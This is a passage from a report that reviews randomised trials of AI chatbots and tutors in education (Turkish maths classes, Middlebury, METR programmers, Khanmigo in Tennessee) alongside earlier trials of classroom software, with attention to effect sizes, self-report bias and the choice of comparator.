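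According to the paper's first version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's maths curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic and pupils then worked through practice problems. The researchers randomised whole classes to practise with the plain chatbot, with the guarded tutor, or with only their books and notes. Every session ended with a closed-book exam without laptops, and each exam question resembled one of the practice problems. Independent graders marked the practice problems and the exam, and both counted towards pupils' grades.

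The table adds the researchers' adjusted differences to the control group's averages.

| Group | Practice score out of 100 | Unaided exam score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.19 SD. A vendor could have truthfully advertised the practice result while its product made pupils worse at maths.

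The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but its effect on exam scores was indistinguishable from zero. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.08 SD, so the trial doesn't rule out a small loss or a small gain. The safeguards largely prevented the harm, but the higher practice scores did not lead to measurable learning.

The plain chatbot's users may have done worse because it taught them wrong methods, or because they copied its answers without learning much. It gave the right answer to the practice problems only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it, but the evidence favours copying. When the chatbot tended to reason wrongly about a practice problem, pupils' marks on that problem fell, but the researchers found no evidence of lower marks on the matching exam question. Errors in arithmetic hurt practice marks about as much as errors in reasoning, although pupils who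 were following the working should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?" If copying was the problem, a more accurate chatbot would not solve it, because pupils could still copy its answers.

It is less clear which safeguard helped, because the guarded tutor had several. Withholding answers alone may not be enough. Walker and colleagues describe a 2026 trial in which US college students who immediately received the answer and an explanation went on to score higher than students whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints.

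### Why another chatbot trial found a gain

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with an ordinary chatbot. In spring 2025, they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the US, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT already open. The others could use only traditional resources, such as Google and Wikipedia.

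The control group averaged 56.3% on an unaided test straight afterwards, and the group with AI access scored 6.7 percentage points higher (0.27 SD). The group with access was 5.1 points ahead on a different unaided test a week later (0.27 SD). About two-thirds of the students with access used the AI, and the estimated effect on those users was 0.40 SD on the first test.

The effect on the first test is large but imprecise. The reported significance level implies a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.51 SD. Students with AI access were also more likely to cheat on that test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could explain up to about a third of the gain. The result from a week later is therefore more convincing.

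How students used the chatbot may explain the difference from the Turkish trial. Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort the ChatGPT conversations by use. Of the students who used AI, 49% mainly worked with it, for example by asking for explanations, while 32% mainly had it do the work. The essays of students who had AI do the work improved by 0.54 SD while they had access, but the gain vanished on an unaided essay a week later. Their test-score gain at that point was 0.19 SD, compared with 0.29 SD for students who worked with the AI.

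This comparison is weakened by the fact that students chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The 0.10 SD gap is also much smaller than the margin of error on either estimate. The estimated effect on test scores was positive even for students who handed over their work, whereas the Turkish pupils with the plain chatbot did worse than the control group. The type of use probably matters, but it doesn't fully explain why one trial found harm and the other a benefit.

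The type of task may explain more. The Turkish pupils were practising a skill, and a pupil who copies a solution gets no practice at solving equations. The Middlebury students were mostly acquiring knowledge, and a student can still learn facts from an AI-written paragraph about gene editing. Students with AI access also spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, which is good preparation for a knowledge test. Contractor and Reyes compared their result with those of 13 randomised experiments and found that losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner.

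The students differed too. The Middlebury students were undergraduates at a college where more than 80% already used AI. Those in the bottom quarter by earlier marks or admissions test scores had estimated gains close to zero. That suggests weaker students might gain less, though the Turkish trial found little evidence that the effects varied between types of pupil.

Neither trial resembles homework, because the researchers kept students in a room for a set time. At Middlebury, AI access did not change how long students spent learning, but many students use AI at home to finish sooner. Walker and colleagues describe a trial with 85 Brazilian undergraduates. Students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, while those without ChatGPT spent 5.8 hours. The ChatGPT group also scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

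A school considering a chatbot should ask which part of an assignment teaches the student something, and whether the chatbot can do that part. If it can, the school has good reason to insist on testing students without it.

### People misjudge their own benefit

Asking users whether a tool helped them is much cheaper than running a trial, but their answers can be badly wrong. The Turkish pupils who used the plain chatbot did worse on the exam without realising it. Those who used the guarded tutor did no better than the control group but believed they had done significantly better.

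Walker and colleagues found the same pattern more widely, with students often reporting better experiences with AI without learning more. In one English trial, pupils aged 14 and 15 understood and remembered texts better when they took notes than when they used a chatbot alone, yet they preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. The effort of taking notes is probably part of what makes it effective, so a tool that removes that effort can both feel helpful and teach less.

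People sometimes estimate AI's effect on their own performance accurately. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their own scores. Students who had been allowed to use AI guessed 3.8 percentage points, close to the measured 5.1. Students without access guessed 25.2 points, about five times the measured effect. But a deployer can only tell whether its users have judged correctly if someone has measured the effect.

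Professionals make the same mistake. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

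The slowdown finding is now dated. It applied to tools from early 2025 and to experts working on large, familiar projects. In February, METR (2026) published results from a newer experiment with 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the original study and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done that way. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took. A deployer should therefore run its comparison before a tool becomes part of everyone's routine, because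 later there may be nobody willing to work without it.

Even a correct measure of speed can overstate the benefit. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in their work's value were only 1.4 to 2 times. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly need one. METR cautions that the value estimates may be too high as well. Its staff looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase on two measures of value. The staff could see public work from two of the seven, and judged that both had exaggerated.

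### Who wrote the test

Exam scores avoid the problem of self-report, but the size of the effect depends partly on who wrote the exam. Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) used the What Works Clearinghouse's study data to compare independent measures with tests written by people who might have a stake in the programme, such as its developers or the researchers studying it. Effects were larger on the second type, and differences in study quality, implementation or students did not explain the gap. The two types also overlapped only slightly in what they measured.

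Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, report that Wolf and Harbatkin found a gap of 0.24 to 0.32 SD between effects on researcher-made and independent tests within the same study. That gap is more than twice Kraft's median effect for education programmes. In their own analysis of 54 outcomes from 32 trials, Gilbert and Soland found an average effect of 0.24 SD on researcher-made tests and 0.10 SD on independent tests.

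Part of the reason may be that a few questions can account for much of the measured effect. In one vocabulary trial, the effect on a single word, "settle", was more than 3 SD, compared with about 0.5 SD for the test as a whole. Gilbert and Soland found that effects were larger on tests where they varied more from question to question. But accounting for this variation reduced the gap between the two types of test only from 0.14 to 0.12 SD, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

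Researchers can reasonably defend closely matched tests on the grounds that a broad exam can miss real learning. Suppose an AI tutor teaches fractions for three weeks, and pupils then get 10 percentage points more of the fractions questions right. On a fractions-only test with an SD of 25 points, the effect is 0.40 SD. On an annual exam where one question in ten is about fractions, the average score rises by 1 point. If that exam has an SD of 20 points, the effect is 0.05 SD. Both figures reflect the same learning, and 0.05 SD on a whole year's maths could be a good result for three weeks of teaching.

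A matched test is unfair when only one group has studied the material. If the comparison pupils spent those three weeks on geometry, the fractions test mostly shows that the tutor covered fractions. The Turkish and Middlebury trials largely avoid this problem because all groups in each trial worked on the same material.

A deployer should base its decision on an independent test of what it wants students to know, and use the matched test to see whether the tool taught its own content. If only the matched test shows a gain, the deployer should ask whether students can answer new questions on the topic or only ones that resemble their practice. Matched tests may not show larger gains than independent tests in every setting. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effects between measurement tools, though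 that is only weak evidence against a gap.

### Compared with what

Each comparator answers a different question.

| Comparator | Question it answers | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Does the tool teach anything? | Whether any extra practice would do as well |
| Usual practice | Is it better than what happens now? | Whether the deployer's own usual practice is similar |
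| The same product without AI | Does the AI feature help? | Whether the product itself is any good |
| A free general chatbot | Is it worth paying for? | Whether either is better than no AI |
| A human tutor | Can it do a tutor's job? | Whether the human tutoring was effective |

A product can outperform one comparator but not another in the same trial. Walker and colleagues describe a Spanish trial in which software controlled when students could consult a chatbot during reading tasks. These students scored higher than students with unrestricted access to the chatbot, but not significantly higher than students with no chatbot. The software could therefore be accurately described as "better than ChatGPT" without having shown a clear benefit. In a US trial on cell division, an AI tutor that used text and images beat a text-only AI tutor but did not beat searching a textbook.

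A tool usually looks better when it is compared with nothing than when it is compared with a good alternative. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports a trial with 274 participants who worked on maths problems. Those who received hints from ChatGPT gained 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. But their gains were not significantly different from those of participants who received hints written by human tutors. The trial suggests that ChatGPT is a useful way to produce hints for software that has none, but it gives a school whose software already has good hints little reason to switch unless the new ones are cheaper.

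The word "equivalent" in the title also overstates the result. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about ±0.29 SD. Contractor and Reyes cite 0.29 SD as the average gain from structured human tutoring programmes, so a trial of this size could easily miss a difference as large as the whole benefit of a tutor. A vendor that says its product is as good as a human tutor should show that the confidence interval excludes any shortfall that would matter.

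The comparison with human tutors also depends on which tutors a buyer has in mind. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* recounts the psychologist Benjamin Bloom's 1984 claim that tutoring could raise achievement by two standard deviations (SD), which would move a median student to the 98th percentile. A gain of 0.29 SD would move the same student to about the 61st. Matching an ordinary tutoring programme would still be a valuable result for a cheap product, even though the gain would be far smaller than Bloom's figure.

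To find out what an AI feature adds, researchers have to compare the same product with and without it, as they have done for Khan Academy's AI tutor. Otherwise, they may credit the feature with benefits that come from exercises and lessons developed over years. This comparison matters most to a school district that already has the product and is considering a more expensive version with AI.

For most other decisions, the best comparison is with what users would do without the tool, which increasingly involves AI. The guarded tutor in the Turkish trial had no measurable benefit over books and notes, but its users scored about 0.18 SD higher on the exam than users of the plain chatbot. A school could therefore gain from switching pupils to such a tutor if they already paste their homework into a free chatbot, but it would have no reason to expect better exam results if they still work from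 books. An anonymous survey of how pupils do their homework would help the school work out which comparison applies.

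## What large trials of earlier classroom software found

A deployer considering a new product should first ask how similar products have done, because most programmes that reached a large trial looked promising beforehand and then made little difference to test scores. That record provides a starting expectation, which is the effect a deployer would predict before seeing any results for the new product. The products in this section predate generative AI.

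### The study that Congress ordered

The No Child Left Behind Act, a school law that preceded ESSA, required a national study of whether classroom technology raises achievement. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007) reports on the study's first year. Developers submitted 160 products. The education department chose 16, partly because earlier research suggested that they worked, and 12 of those had won or been nominated for awards.

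In the 2004–05 school year, 439 teachers in 132 schools volunteered to take part. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose which teachers could use a product. The other teachers taught as usual, with whatever other software they had. The table shows the pupils' average end-of-year scores.

| Subject and grade | Pupils | Logged use per pupil | Score with the products | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
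| Reading, first grade | 2,619 | About 30 hours | 50.2 | 49.5 |
| Reading, fourth grade | 2,265 | 7 hours on one product, 20 on another | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Maths, sixth grade | 3,136 | About 17 hours | 52.2 | 50.8 |
| Algebra, mostly ninth grade | 1,404 | 15 hours | 37.3% | 38.1% |

The first three rows use a scale with a national average of 50 and a standard deviation (SD) of about 21, so the largest difference among them is about 0.07 SD. None of the four differences was significant. But about nine in ten teachers said they would use the products again, so a district that relied on its teachers' opinions would have renewed the licences.

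In a second report under the same title, Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues (2009) give separate results for 10 of the products, using data from both years of the study. Only LeapTrack, a reading program for fourth graders, had a significant positive effect, estimated at about 0.09 SD. If all 10 products had no effect, the chance that at least one would do this well is about 5%, so luck is an unlikely but plausible explanation.

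### The publishers' replies

Publishers and some researchers objected that teachers had hardly used the software. Trotter (2007) reports in *Major Study on Software Stirs Debate* that pupils used it for only about 10% of their lesson time in the subject. Margaret Honey, a researcher who had advised on the study's design, was baffled that anyone expected a major effect from so little use. Even if the software made that tenth of lesson time twice as effective, pupils who normally gain 0.40 SD a year would gain only an extra 0.04 SD, which this study would probably have missed.

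Mark Dynarski, who led the study, replied that the teachers had received training and support, and that the 10% reflected their professional judgement about when the software was useful. A district has to predict how its own teachers will use the software, though Honey may be right about what it could do with more use. The study left vendors to help teachers and encourage use, much as they would after an ordinary sale. The study also paid for computers and upgrades that some districts might not have bought, according to THE Journal's *DOE Software Study* (2007).

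More use might not have helped much. In the first year, the fourth-grade reading products had larger effects in classes that used them more, but the maths products did not. Neither result proves whether more use helps, because teachers chose how much to use the software.

Teachers' reports of use can also be misleading. In sixth-grade maths, teachers reported 51 hours over the year, while the available software logs recorded about 17 hours per pupil. Pupils may have been logged on for only part of some lessons, which would explain some of the gap. A deployer should still ask a vendor for logged hours per pupil, averaged over everyone who was supposed to use the product.

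Another complaint was that the first report averaged good products with weak ones. Education Week (2007) printed a letter from an education technology executive who objected that Cognitive Tutor, an algebra course built around tutoring software, had been grouped with weaker programs. Buyers could reasonably share this objection, since they choose individual products. But the developers had joined on the understanding that only group results would appear, and Cognitive Tutor's separate result in the second report was not significant either. The separate results were also imprecise. Dynarski said that too few schools had used some of the products to allow direct comparisons, as Viadero (2009) reports in *Reading, Math Software Found to Have Little Effect on Scores*.

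The software industry's trade association added that some products had fitted badly with the local curriculum, and that one year was too early to judge. Campuzano and colleagues checked the point about timing with the 115 teachers who stayed in the study for a second year. The algebra products did significantly better in the second year than in the first, the sixth-grade maths products did significantly worse, and the reading products showed no significant change. A second year may therefore improve results for some software, but a vendor can't assume that it will.

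### Laptops in Peru

The One Laptop per Child project aimed to give cheap laptops to children in poor countries. Peru received about 902,000 of them, more than any other country. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial in 318 rural primary schools there. The programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, and pupils used computers much more at school and at home. After 15 months, the researchers found no evidence of better scores in maths or language.

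*Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether pupils would benefit once schools had longer to learn how to use the laptops. It covered 531 other Peruvian schools, 296 of them randomly assigned to the programme. Using eight years of national exams for second graders, it ruled out average gains above 0.05 SD in maths and 0.03 SD in reading. A later summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026), also reports no effect on whether pupils finished school or went to university. Control schools eventually received some laptops, which weakened the comparison, but the findings held for the earlier years, when the difference in access was larger.

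A survey of 140 of the schools suggests that so little changed because lessons stayed largely the same. Computer use in lessons rose only slightly, and the programme did not improve teachers' digital skills, although the government had planned 40 hours of training for them. Pupils became 0.40 SD better at using the programme's own laptops, which held about 200 e-books, but no better at using the internet.

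Cueto and colleagues note that trials of specific learning platforms have had better results, especially when pupils used them after school. Those pupils often also received extra teaching time, which may partly explain the results.

### Two maths programs with better results

Cognitive Tutor later had a much larger trial, with more than 17,000 students in 147 schools (Morones, 2013, *Learning Algebra*). The researchers randomly assigned schools either to adopt the course or to keep their existing one. According to the Institute of Education Sciences' page *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, test scores did not differ significantly in the first year, but in the second year, with new students, high schools using the course scored about 0.2 SD higher. That difference would move a median student to the 58th percentile. The estimate for middle schools was similar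 but not significant, possibly because the sample was smaller.

Teachers may have needed a year to get used to the course, which would fit the improvement in algebra in the study for Congress. Sales and Pane (2018) examined the software's logs and found that students often moved on before mastering a topic and worked through units out of order. Both habits were substantially more common in the second year, so the improvement did not come from using the software more as its designers intended. Experienced teachers may have overridden the software to keep students in step with the rest of the class.

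The trial produced four main results, one for each of two kinds of school in each of two years, and only one was significant. A vendor could truthfully claim a top evidence tier based on that one result. The first-year result is more relevant to a district that plans to try such a course for a single year.

ASSISTments, the maths practice tool, has a more consistent record. It gives pupils hints and feedback on their homework and shows teachers which problems the class got wrong. In *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement*, Roschelle, Feng and colleagues tested it with 2,850 seventh graders in Maine. Pupils in the schools that used it scored significantly higher on a standardised test at the end of the year, and those with low earlier scores gained most, according to WestEd, the research organisation that ran the follow-up trial. But Maine was an unusually easy place to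 use such a tool because the state had already given every middle school pupil a laptop, as The Hechinger Report points out.

The second trial took place in 63 schools in North Carolina. According to *ASSISTments Replication Study* (2022), it had a more diverse sample than the first and relied on local maths coaches instead of the tool's developers. School closures in spring 2020 cut short the year of use and prevented the testing planned for that spring. The foundation Arnold Ventures had already agreed to pay for a follow-up a year later, so the researchers did not choose the later test after seeing the results.

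Arnold Ventures' *A Replication Randomized Controlled Trial (RCT) of ASSISTments, an Online Study Tool* reports that pupils from the ASSISTments schools did better on the eighth-grade state test, by about 31% of a normal year's progress. Pupils of that age gain roughly 0.3 SD a year in maths, so the benefit was about 0.1 SD. This is good evidence that the tool works outside Maine and without its developers present. ASSISTments also required less change than many products do, because most maths teachers already set homework and go over it in class.

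### The average of 141 trials

A few well-known trials could give a misleading picture, so *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) reviews 141 trials with 1.2 million pupils. The Education Endowment Foundation commissioned 82 of them, and the US centre behind the software study for Congress commissioned the other 59. Both funders publish every result, so disappointing trials are not left out. The trials covered many kinds of programme besides software, including phonics, chess lessons and school breakfasts.

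The average effect was 0.06 SD, or 0.04 SD if more precise trials count for more. Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes* translates the larger figure into a 51.7% chance that a random pupil from the programme group would outscore a random pupil from the comparison group. Kraft's median of 0.10 SD is somewhat higher, perhaps because he drew on a wider literature in which researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results.

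The average confidence interval was 0.30 SD wide. A trial with that precision and an estimate of 0.06 SD would have an interval from −0.09 to 0.21, which includes both modest harm and what Kraft would call a large benefit. Only nine of the 141 trials had at least an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.06 SD.

### Null results and uninformative results

When a trial finds no significant effect, the product may do almost nothing, or the trial may have been too imprecise to tell. The long-term study in Peru is a fairly clear null result, because it ruled out all but very small average gains in test scores.

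Destination Reading, a first-grade program in the study for Congress, had an estimated effect of 0.09 SD, almost the same as LeapTrack's. Its interval was wider, from −0.07 to 0.26 SD, compared with 0.02 to 0.16 SD for LeapTrack. Only LeapTrack's result was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that LeapTrack worked and Destination Reading did not.

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis distinguished the two situations with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of a trial's data if the programme works divided by their probability if it has no effect. For programmes that work, they assumed effects mostly between 0 and 0.4 SD, with small effects more likely than large ones. They counted a factor above 3 as evidence of a benefit, a factor below 1/3 as evidence of no effect, and anything between as uninformative. They found that 23% of the trials gave evidence of a benefit, 38% gave evidence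 of no effect, and 40% were uninformative. The same method gives a factor of about 9 for LeapTrack and about 1 for Destination Reading.

The 40% figure for uninformative trials depends partly on how large an effect one expects from a programme that works. Simpson objected in *Whose Prior is it Anyway?* that the researchers behind many of these trials had designed them to find larger effects, and that fewer trials look uninformative if one expects larger effects too. In reply, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis repeated the calculation under a range of assumptions in *The value of consensus priors* and found that 28% to 57% of the trials were uninformative. The 40% figure is therefore uncertain, but the share was large under every assumption they tried.

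Nevill, the Education Endowment Foundation's head of evaluation, defended its trials in a blog post, *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?* She pointed out that the trials also measure costs, outcomes such as motivation, and how well schools carried out a programme. They usually compare a programme with normal practice, so finding no difference could mean that both worked equally well. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would take more than 800 schools, and such a small effect might not justify an expensive programme. She would rather fund more moderate-sized trials and combine their results.

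Nevill's argument about cost is weaker for cheap software, which needs only a small effect to justify its price. By the earlier comparison with ordinary school spending, an effect of 0.05 SD for a $30 licence would be a bargain, provided the software didn't displace something better. Trials that cannot detect an effect this small leave a buyer unsure whether such software is worth buying.

Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, found that the intervals in the foundation's trials had not narrowed appreciably up to 2025. For programmes that many schools already use, they recommend preregistered quasi-experiments, which can include far more pupils at lower cost. When researchers checked such methods against randomised trials of English school programmes, the typical bias was between 0.01 and 0.03 SD. That is small, but 0.03 SD is half the average effect in the 141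 trials. Sims and colleagues also warn that the bias is much harder to control when individual pupils rather than whole schools decide whether to take part.

### A starting expectation for a new product

A deployer can reasonably start by expecting that offering a new product to pupils in ordinary schools will raise their scores on an independent test by 0.06 SD compared with usual practice. Results in the 141 trials varied more than chance would explain. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.06 SD, which would put most programmes between −0.06 and 0.18 SD. A vendor that promises 0.30 SD is claiming far more than most tested programmes have achieved.

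The starting figure should be lower if a product gets little use, since software that takes up a tenth of lesson time, or laptops that teachers rarely build into lessons, can't raise test scores much. It should be higher if the product fits closely with what teachers already do, as ASSISTments does with homework.

Evidence from only a closely supported pilot also calls for caution. Among the Education Endowment Foundation's trials, those under ideal conditions had an average effect of 0.05 SD, while those under more ordinary conditions, with less involvement from developers, averaged 0.01 SD. The trials tested different programmes, so the comparison doesn't prove that any one programme became less effective as it grew. But most districts will use the product under ordinary conditions.

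There are good reasons to apply this record to AI. Many of the obstacles were in the schools, not the software, and a better model does not add hours to the timetable or make reluctant pupils log in. Low use has also been a problem in trials of AI tutors. Some older products also came with similar promises. Cognitive Tutor, for example, already used detailed computer models of students' thinking to adapt its teaching to each student.

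The case against using these earlier results as a starting point is that the technology has changed a great deal. The software in the study for Congress was more than 20 years old by 2026, and it could not discuss a pupil's mistake or answer an unexpected question. AI can do both, but it can also write a pupil's essay, so it can do more harm as well as more good. The harm that the plain chatbot did in the Turkish trial would be unusual for an older product. Most of the 141 trials did not test software, so their average is only a rough guide even to conventional software. Effect sizes also depend on how a trial was run, as Simpson stresses, so 0.06 SD would be the wrong starting point for a narrow test or for tutoring that adds hours of teaching.

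These objections justify more uncertainty about AI products, but they don't clearly show whether the average effect should be higher or lower. A deployer could keep 0.06 SD as its central estimate and double the spread, which would make effects between about −0.18 and 0.30 SD plausible. With a range that wide, a reasonably precise trial of the AI product should count for much more than the results of older programmes.

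## What trials of AI tutors have found

Deployers can use trials of AI tutors to check whether the expectation drawn from older software holds for AI products. The main results of the large trials published in 2026 ranged from a loss of 0.37 SD to a gain of 0.32 SD. In several of these trials, most students hardly used the tutor.

### Fifty-two strong studies

Walker and colleagues' review, which Stanford's AI Hub for Education published on 10 November 2026, has the broadest scope. The hub's repository of research on AI in education held 1,686 papers at the end of June, and the reviewers judged 52 of them to be strong randomised trials or quasi-experiments.

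That is only 3% of the papers, but many of the others were descriptive studies or literature reviews that never tried to measure an effect. The newest studies give a fairer rate. Twenty of the 52 came from an earlier edition of the review. For the update, the reviewers started with 868 newly added papers, of which 201 were trials or quasi-experiments. A language model screened 185 of these against criteria based on the What Works Clearinghouse's handbook and passed 81. Researchers read those 81 and the 16 that the model had not screened, and found that 32 met the standard, about one in six of the studies that set out to measure an effect. The model may have rejected some good studies, and the repository may miss trials published elsewhere because it draws mainly on a single preprint server.

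Few of the 52 studies are directly relevant to a school. Forty-two tested tools for students, and only five of those took place in US schools. Most of the new studies involved university students or other adults. Of the 28 student studies in the update, 17 had fewer than 200 participants, and one had 20. Studies that small would usually fail to detect an effect the size of the one older software had.

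Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students learn when they use it to understand material than to produce work, though neither use helps consistently. Some of the best new evidence of harm comes from ALEKS, a maths practice platform. Researchers used 3.2 million records from before and after ChatGPT's release to compare text problems, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were harder to paste. After the release, older students working unsupervised spent less time on the text problems. When they later answered similar questions under supervision, their odds of getting a text problem right had fallen by about 25% relative to the graph problems. A general decline in effort or ability should have affected both kinds of problem, so copying is a likely explanation, although the researchers could not see which students used AI.

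The evidence on AI as a study aid is more mixed. In a trial with 58 US high school students, those who studied neuroscience with an interactive AI tool remembered more after several days than those who read a digital textbook. In Germany, 50 student teachers learned no more from a physics chatbot than from Excel, but they enjoyed the chatbot more. In Taiwan, 770 students on a five-month programming course all had the same AI tutor, but some received practice problems in an order that adapted to their behaviour. Those students scored 0.15 SD higher than the others on an unaided test. The gain came from the choice of problems, not from access to a chatbot.

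The conclusion about explaining versus producing is plausible, but it rests mostly on comparisons between studies with different students, tasks and tools. Few researchers have randomly assigned students to use the same AI in different ways.

### Two years with Khanmigo in Tennessee

The longest school trial appeared after the review's cut-off. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor in Khan Academy's practice software, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The pupils were behind in maths and already attended small-group remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, scheduled daily. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, which offers hints and questions but not answers. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the 18 schools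 included other practice software.

Pupils in the chosen grades scored 0.02 SD higher on the district's maths test in the first year and 0.08 SD higher in the second. The combined estimate was 0.06 SD a year, with a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.13. The abstract gives the benefit as "about 0.06 to 0.08", but 0.08 is the second year's result alone, and the difference between the years could easily be due to chance. The better estimate for a district to use is therefore 0.06 SD, which is also the average for the 141 older trials.

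These figures include pupils who caught up and left the remedial sessions. Pupils left when their scores improved, so an analysis of only those who remained would omit any pupils the software had helped enough to leave. Including them dilutes the estimate, because they no longer used the software in those sessions. Assuming that pupils benefited only while they attended, Oreopoulos and Low estimate an effect of 0.14 SD for a pupil who took part for the whole second year.

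The choice of test may make the software look slightly more effective than it is. Khan Academy used each pupil's previous score on the same test to select exercises, so the practice closely matched what the test covers. The researchers also registered Tennessee's state exam as a main outcome, but those results are still to come.

The trial compared Khan Academy plus its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with ordinary remedial work, and no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. To judge what the AI added, Oreopoulos and Low divided the gain by the hours of practice and got 0.0072 SD per hour. An earlier quasi-experimental study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor estimated 0.0047 SD per hour on average, and 0.0086 in classrooms where pupils turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. Practice alone could therefore account for the whole gain. The Tennessee estimate is too imprecise to prove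 that Khanmigo added nothing, but records of how pupils used it make a large contribution unlikely.

Oreopoulos and Low matched message logs to exercise records for 563 pupils in the second year. Almost all of them, 96%, messaged Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages contained little mathematical thinking:

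| What pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A low-effort reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the maths | 9.3% |

The bare answers are ambiguous, because a tutor that keeps asking questions will get short replies. The low use is harder to explain away, because the software was free to pupils, they had time set aside for it, and a teacher was in the room. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this had no detectable effect on how often pupils wrote in it.

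*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial in the same district, which isolated the AI's effect by giving all pupils the same practice software and only some of them an AI tutor. According to Walker and colleagues, the trial involved 6,997 pupils in 20 schools. The AI slowed pupils down, so they completed fewer questions, and it did not improve their overall results on a later test. When pupils had to get three questions right in a row before moving on, those with the AI did better on one of the questions they had practised, but not on the broader measure. The experiment lasted only one class period, so it can't show what a year of such tutoring would do.

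At about $15 per pupil per year, the Khan Academy package still looks like good value for a district that already staffs remedial sessions. But the two trials give that district little reason to pay extra for the AI tutor.

### Pupils who never logged in

In Tennessee, the software at least replaced an existing lesson. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials in which even that often did not happen. The researchers gave primary school pupils in two US districts an AI reading tutor and randomly assigned some of them to use it with a human helper. The helpers encouraged the children and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. They were after-school programme staff in one district and middle school students in the other.

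All the pupils were supposed to have at least two half-hour sessions a week, for between 14 and 31 weeks. Among those left to work alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used the tutor. Average use was 2.2 and 5.2 minutes a week, compared with the 30 minutes the provider recommended. Pupils who used it were more likely to be high achievers already. Some of the children were only in first grade, so these figures probably reflect what the adults arranged as much as what the children wanted.

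Working with a helper raised the number of stories pupils read by 71% in one district and 80% in the other, but the gain in time was only about 22 minutes over the whole study in the first district and 98 in the second. Reading scores did not improve. Since both groups had the AI tutor, the trials can't show whether it teaches reading. They do show that a district could buy the tutor, schedule time for it, pay for extra staff, and still get very little use.

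Use can be higher. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a district in Arizona that gave 6,000 middle school pupils access to Goblins, a maths practice website where they can talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher. Half of them solved at least two problems a week, and this half scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. This again compares keen users with everyone else, so it is weak evidence that Goblins raises scores. The share of pupils who used it is encouraging, but two problems a week is not much, and only 6% of pupils reached half an hour.

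People can learn a lot from an AI tutor when they do use one. The *StudentBench* (2026) study gave 2,383 people AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring on questions from the GRE, an admissions test for postgraduate courses. AI tutors and expert human tutors produced equivalent gains, within a margin the researchers treated as negligible. One AI tutor did this for about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human. Oreopoulos and Low also cite a trial in 11 Ghanaian schools, where two sessions a week with an AI maths tutor on WhatsApp improved pupils' growth in scores by about 0.36 SD. Maths scores also rose in Sierra Leone when teachers built Google's AI tutor into half of their lessons.

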